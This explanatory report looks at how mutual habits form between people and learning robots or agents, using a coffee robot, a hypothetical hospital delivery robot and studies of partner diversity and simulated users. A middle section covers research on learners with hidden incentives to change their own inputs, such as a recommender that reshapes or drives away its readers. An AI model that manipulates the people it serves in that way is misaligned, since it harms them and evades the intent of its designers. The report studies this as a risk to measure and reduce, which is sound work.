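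Customers also seemed to talk to the robot less when they came back. The robot responded to a median of 6 remarks on first visits and 0.5 on return visits. This could be the novelty effect, or regulars learning to get their coffee efficiently, but the count covered only remarks that the robot answered, so some of the decline may have come from the robot answering less often. It alternated between a chatty mode and a terse one, in which it did not start conversations and ignored remarks that were not clearly meant for it. Because the researchers had to exclude some days, the robot was terse throughout the third week. Three people also made more than half of the return visits, so their habits had a large effect on the result.

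Other people changed the conversations too. Nearly half the orders involved a group, and the robot typically answered eight remarks during a group order and two when a customer came alone. It could not tell who was speaking, so it treated everything it heard as coming from the person who had ordered. The summary in a customer's file could therefore include things a friend had said. Once, five people from the same group ordered within 16 minutes, and the robot started a new conversation each time as though the previous one had ended.

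One customer, visiting with a group, discovered the volume knob on a speaker under the counter. On two later visits, this customer turned the robot's sound off soon after ordering and left it off. The robot continued to listen, generate replies and record them as spoken, because it could not detect that nobody could hear it. Pineda and colleagues discarded the recordings made while the sound was off. Because the robot's logs were not reliable enough, they had to go through the video by hand to recover much of what had happened, including who the customers were and when they were in groups.

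## How to trace a behaviour to its cause and which conditions favour it

Video alone could not show why the coffee robot's regular customers seemed to talk to it less. To tell the possible explanations apart, researchers have to change one thing and see whether the behaviour changes with it.

### A robot that waits outside Ward 6

Suppose a robot delivers medicine to eight hospital wards. It learns from experience and loses one point for every second until a nurse takes the medicine. In its first month, it drives straight to the desk in every ward. By the third month, it usually stops for about 40 seconds outside Ward 6 only, although nobody programmed it to wait.

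The nurses may have helped to create the robot's habit of waiting in the corridor. Ward 6 is narrow, so a nurse who sees the robot in the corridor goes out to meet it before it can block the beds. This shortens the delivery, so the robot learns to wait, and the more reliably it waits, the more often the nurses come out. In that case, the waiting would be emergent behaviour. But the ward's doors may be slow, which would make the waiting an effect of the task. The robot may also have learned through practice when the corridor is busy, whatever the nurses did. Or a broken door may have blocked it by chance for a few days early on, and it has hardly tried driving straight in since.

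Five tests help to separate these explanations:

| Test | One possible outcome | The other outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Swap partners: send a new robot to Ward 6 | It waits from the first day, so the cause lies in the ward or in what the nurses already do | It drives straight in, so the old robot's experience is part of the cause |
| Freeze one learner: have the nurses collect medicine only at the desk for a month | The old robot, still learning, keeps waiting, so the nurses' coming out does not maintain the habit | The waiting fades, so the nurses were maintaining it |
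| Replay recorded actions: train a new robot in simulation with recordings of the nurses' movements | It learns to wait, so the nurses' usual movements are enough, even when they cannot respond to it | It learns to wait only with live nurses, so their response matters |
| Shorten the planning horizon: train new robots to count only the current delivery | They learn to wait, so waiting probably pays off within a single delivery | They do not, so the old robot probably learned to wait because of its effect on later deliveries |
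| Compare early with late encounters: look up the waiting times since the first day | The robot always waited there, which points to the doors or to a designed feature | The waiting grew over several weeks, which points to learning or to some change in the ward |

The result of a swap can depend on how soon researchers check it. If the nurses of Ward 6 changed places with those of Ward 3, the robot would probably still wait outside Ward 6 the next day, because it has stored the habit. The researchers would need to check whether it still waited there after several weeks with the new nurses. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) describes a similar swap between programs in a cooking game, where an agent got a new partner halfway through. A version of the agent that could not revise its first estimate of its partner's strategy stayed biased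 towards the old partner's strategy, and its reward dropped in the second half.

To find out why the robot waits, it would be more useful for the hospital to start again with several new robots, let only some of them learn, and see which ones begin to wait than to stop the current robot from learning. The current robot would keep waiting regardless of what had taught it to. The hospital would need several new robots because the same software can develop a habit in one run and not in another. It would also need a similar ward whose nurses had never worked with the robot. The nurses of Ward 6 already expect robots to wait, so a new robot there would not show how the habit began.

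The replay test checks whether the nurses were responding to the robot. Perhaps they go out to the corridor at ten every morning to fetch clean linen, and the robot has learned their timetable. In a replay, the recorded nurses come out at ten whatever the robot does, so it could still learn to wait. The recording has to match the robot's arrival times, though. If the robot arrives a minute later than on the original day, it will miss the nurses, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that live interaction was essential.

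An easier check is to take the robot away for a few days and see whether the nurses still come to the door. Sagheb and colleagues mention studies that measured influence this way, but their definition also requires that the influence benefit the robot. If the nurses came out to look at the robot but took no medicine from it, that wouldn't count as influence, because it wouldn't shorten the robot's deliveries.

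Comparing early with late encounters requires a second ward as a control, because a software update or the novelty effect wearing off could change the robot's deliveries everywhere at about the same time. If waiting increased only at Ward 6, neither would be a likely cause.

### Six conditions and how far anyone has tested them

In 2012, Yong Xu and others ran an experiment with 37 people and a virtual restaurant to try to find the conditions under which a person and a machine start adapting to each other (listed by Kumar and colleagues). The table gives six plausible conditions for emergent behaviour and the closest controlled comparison for each. "No" in the last column means that none of the experiments described so far made the comparison with a person and a physical robot.

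| Condition | Closest controlled comparison | With a person and a physical robot? |
|---|---|---|
| Each side's reward depends on the other | Small robot cars with and without automatic steering | No. The stakes linked two people |
| Both sides can change | A machine that adapted or stayed fixed, in a computer game | No |
| The robot counts reward across encounters | Cars that planned for one encounter or for many, in a driving simulator | Partly. The drone that planned ahead also varied its stopping distance |
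| The robot remembers between encounters | A robot arm that did or did not learn a person's habits | Yes, but the people had practised behaving consistently |
| The robot meets few kinds of partner | Agents trained with similar or varied partners, in cooking games | No |
| The robot adapts fast relative to the person | A machine with seven speeds, in a computer game | Partly. A walking robot eased off quickly or slowly |

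Reward dependence is the hardest of these conditions to judge, because researchers usually build it into the task. Sagheb and colleagues restrict their theory to situations where the robot's success depends on the person and the person is willing to change in response, so their experiments cannot show what happens without that dependence. Shirado and colleagues' experiment with robot cars comes closest to a test. Automatic steering reduced what each driver had at stake and turn-taking vanished, though the lower stakes did not explain all of the loss.

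There is better evidence that it matters whether both sides can change. Chasnov and colleagues tested their machine at seven adaptation speeds, from zero to fast, and found a shift from one equilibrium to another across that range. Each person played at every speed twice, in random order, so the shift cannot come from having different people in each condition.

Biswas and colleagues made a similar comparison between programs in their cooking game. Agents trained by existing methods with scripted partners succeeded about 95 per cent of the time with scripted partners, but between 35 and 56 per cent of the time with partners that adapted to them. Training with adaptive partners raised the lower rates to between 68 and 92 per cent, and the gain was clear for three of the five methods.

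The evidence from people working with a learning robot is weaker, because van Zoelen and colleagues did not assign some people in the rock-clearing game to adapt and others not to. A controlled version could ask half the participants to follow a fixed routine.

Nor is it necessary for both sides to change, since the car that drivers learned to ignore had fixed software.

### Short-sighted learners that act as if they plan ahead

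The comparisons between the two versions of LILI, and between the short-term and long-term driving planners, suggest that a long planning horizon favours steering. Shortening the robot's horizon, the obvious safeguard, can fail to prevent it.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learning programs that change their own input data. A news recommender, for example, can become more accurate by modelling its readers better, but also by changing them or driving some away until those who remain are easier to predict.

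A program with a discount factor of 0 should never give anything up now to change what it will encounter later. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which the program plays against its own previous move:

| | It cooperated last time | It defected last time |
|---|---|---|
| It cooperates now | 0 | −1 |
| It defects now | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Whatever the program did last time, it gains half a point now by defecting but loses a full point on the next move. A short-sighted program should therefore always defect and score −0.5 each time, while one that planned ahead would always cooperate and score 0. For the hospital robot, cooperating would be like waiting outside a ward where the nurses have not yet learned to come out, which delays today's delivery but may speed up later ones.

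An ordinary short-sighted program learned to defect. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with duplicates of the best-performing fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The discount factor was still 0 and the rewards were unchanged, but when the population was large, the copies often learned to cooperate. Copies that had been cooperating scored better when the training method compared them, so it kept them and discarded the others.

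A hospital could do the same thing without realising it. Suppose it has 20 robots, and every month its engineers copy the software of the fastest ones onto the slowest. Robots whose waiting has taught the nurses to come out will be among the fastest, so waiting will spread through the fleet, even though no robot's software takes account of anything beyond the current delivery.

Krueger and colleagues also found cooperation without any selection between copies. They ran plain Q-learning five times with a discount factor of 0, and in three of the runs the program went on cooperating in about 80 to 90 per cent of its moves. The program could not see its previous move, so it judged each action by the average reward that had followed it. It also tended to repeat itself. Suppose its previous move matched its present one 80 per cent of the time. The average rewards would be

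cooperating: 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−1) = −0.2

defecting: 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.3

In this calculation, cooperating looks better whenever the two moves match more than 75 per cent of the time, even though defecting would earn more on every move.

This makes the horizon test for Ward 6 harder to interpret. If a short-sighted robot still learns to wait, the reason may be that waiting saves time on the current delivery, or that the robot learned it by one of these indirect routes. The engineers would have to check how they select software between versions and what the robot can observe about its own past.

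Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, is a form of the partner swap. They rotated the programs through several copies of the game, so that each program dealt with the results of another's last move. This reduced cooperation to nearly the ordinary level in most cases, but cooperation stayed as high as 20 per cent when ten programs were compared after every move. Context swapping did not work well in a simulated news service, where population-based training had made readers' interests shift faster and further.

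The hospital could do the equivalent by rotating its robots between wards. This would probably help least if they all ran the same learned policy, because the nurses would meet the same behaviour from every robot. None of Krueger and colleagues' programs had a human partner, so the experiments show how a short-sighted robot could learn to invest in changing people, but not how often this happens.

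### Memory and speed

A robot that remembers a person can build on their earlier interactions. Cuellar and colleagues' paint-mixing experiment showed that this helps a robot plan, but not whether it makes mutual habits more likely, because the participants' behaviour was meant to stay the same. Ayub and colleagues compared more and less forgetful robots, but they measured accuracy and trust rather than mutual habits.

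People's memory alone can keep a pattern going. If the hospital wiped its robot's memory every night, the nurses would still remember that it had waited, and they might go out to meet it as soon as it appeared. That could teach the robot to wait again.

Speed seems to affect which outcome a pair reaches more than whether they reach one, since people in Chasnov and colleagues' experiment reached a stable outcome with both the slow machine and the fast one. The effect depends on each partner's speed relative to the other's, and a robot can cause trouble by correcting errors too fast or by easing off too slowly.

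### Training with many kinds of partner

An agent that always practises with the same partner can learn conventions that nobody else shares. The extreme case is self-play, where an agent learns by playing with copies of itself. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) introduced a remedy called Fictitious Co-Play and tested it in the cooking game Overcooked.

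The researchers first trained 32 agents separately by self-play. Each agent started from different random settings, so they could develop different conventions, such as which way to step when two cooks meet. The researchers saved a copy of each agent at the start of its training, halfway to its final score, and at the end, to get beginners, average players and experts. They then froze these copies and trained a new agent to work with any of them.

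In an online study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with agents trained in different ways. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered the most soup, and people preferred it to the other agents, including one whose training partner was a program that imitated human players. The other agents tended to keep to one of the two cooking pots, whereas people and the Fictitious Co-Play agent used both about equally.

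A version trained by the same method, but without the beginners and average players as partners, did worse, which is the clearest evidence that variety caused the improvement. It made 4.7 deliveries per game instead of 10.6 with a program that imitated people, and 1.0 instead of 8.6 with a partner that acted at random. It also did significantly worse with real people.

In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained agents by self-play in a simple foraging game, where two players earn a reward only if both go to the same one of two locations. Agents that had trained with many different locations coped well with new ones but did worse with a new partner, because they had still formed private conventions during training.

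The researchers then trained an agent with a variety of these self-play partners in many different surroundings. With a new partner in new locations, it scored about twice as much as the agents trained only by self-play. In Overcooked, 73 people played one short game with this agent and one with each of five others, including one trained by Fictitious Co-Play. The new agent scored highest, even though it had never trained in those kitchens and four of the others had. People also found it the most adaptable and the least frustrating.

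The new agent had also learned to predict what would happen next, and it did clearly worse without this ability, so partner variety does not explain the whole gap. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) also reports a benefit from training with varied, imperfect partners, based on one-minute games with 40 people.

However, the training partners have to vary in the right ways. *Moving Out* (2025) tested agents in a simulation where partners move objects that obey physical laws. Agents trained with one method designed to produce varied partners completed 63 per cent of a task with familiar imitations of human players and 38 per cent with unfamiliar ones. The paper attributes the gap to training partners that differed in their broad choices, such as going left or right, but moved in much the same way. Biswas and colleagues' results similarly suggest that training with partners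 who cook different things but never adapt prepares an agent poorly for partners who adapt.

Researchers have barely begun to test this on physical robots. *Cognition to Control* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that learned with simulated carriers and then carried loads with a person. On one task, the robot succeeded in all five trials with one version of its controller and in two with the other. Because the trials compared controllers, they cannot show how much partner variety contributed.

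All the tests with people used short games and agents that had finished learning. They show that varied training reduces the private conventions an agent brings to its first meeting with a person. None shows whether such training would also stop a home robot that keeps learning from forming new habits with a family over months of living with them.

### What simulated people can reveal

Many of these comparisons would have been impractical without simulated partners, which can play thousands of games and behave identically each time. They also help expose private conventions. Tests with Strouse and colleagues' program that imitated people showed that leaving out the weaker training partners was harmful, and the study with real people confirmed it. Researchers can also use simulated people to test whether a robot would cope if people changed in a particular way. Sagheb and colleagues tested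 two robots on three tasks with 50 simulated people, each of whom met each robot 100 times. Whenever these people changed their rules for responding, the robot that modelled the rules as fixed had to relearn them. The robot that allowed for such changes influenced the simulated people more often in all three tasks.

But the researchers wrote the rules for how these simulated people changed, so the simulation could show that a robot would fail if real people behaved that way, but not that real people do behave that way.

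Simulated people also differ from real ones in ways that could hide a problem. In *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), 45 people worked with AI assistants in a simulated kitchen. Simulated users reproduced most of the differences between people, such as how much they trusted the assistant, but spoke to it far more often than the real people did. A robot tested with them might never encounter a partner who says nothing. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites findings that simulated chat users are too cooperative and that simulated customers differ less between groups than real ones do. If the same is true of simulated partners for robots, tests with them would be especially bad at revealing exploitation.

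Researchers often use simulated partners to rank agents before testing them with people. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) gave such partners human-like limits on perception and movement. These partners behaved much like real players but varied less. A planned study will test whether the rankings hold with people.

The simulated robot can also make a simulation misleading. Dallas, Getachew and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming*, found that people's workload differed significantly between virtual and real versions of the same kind of teamwork. Their strategies, their ideas about how the robots worked and the type of trust they had in them also differed.

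For repeated interaction, the most serious problem with the data is the point at which they were collected. Suppose 90 per cent of drivers yield to a new car at their first encounter, and the share falls by a tenth at each encounter after that. If a company records only first encounters, it will build simulated drivers who yield 90 per cent of the time at every encounter.

| Encounter | Simulated drivers who yield | Real drivers who yield |
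|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 90% | 59% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% |
| 20 | 90% | 12% |

Over 20 encounters, a simulated driver yields 18 times on average and a real one about eight. Simulating a million more drivers would make the company's estimate more precise but no more accurate. The model would still pass a check against new recordings of first encounters.

A useful simulated driver needs a rule for how people adapt to the car. To estimate that rule, the company would have to follow the same drivers over many encounters with at least two versions of the car. Recording only late encounters would not be enough, because drivers who have adapted to one version may respond differently if the company changes how the car drives.
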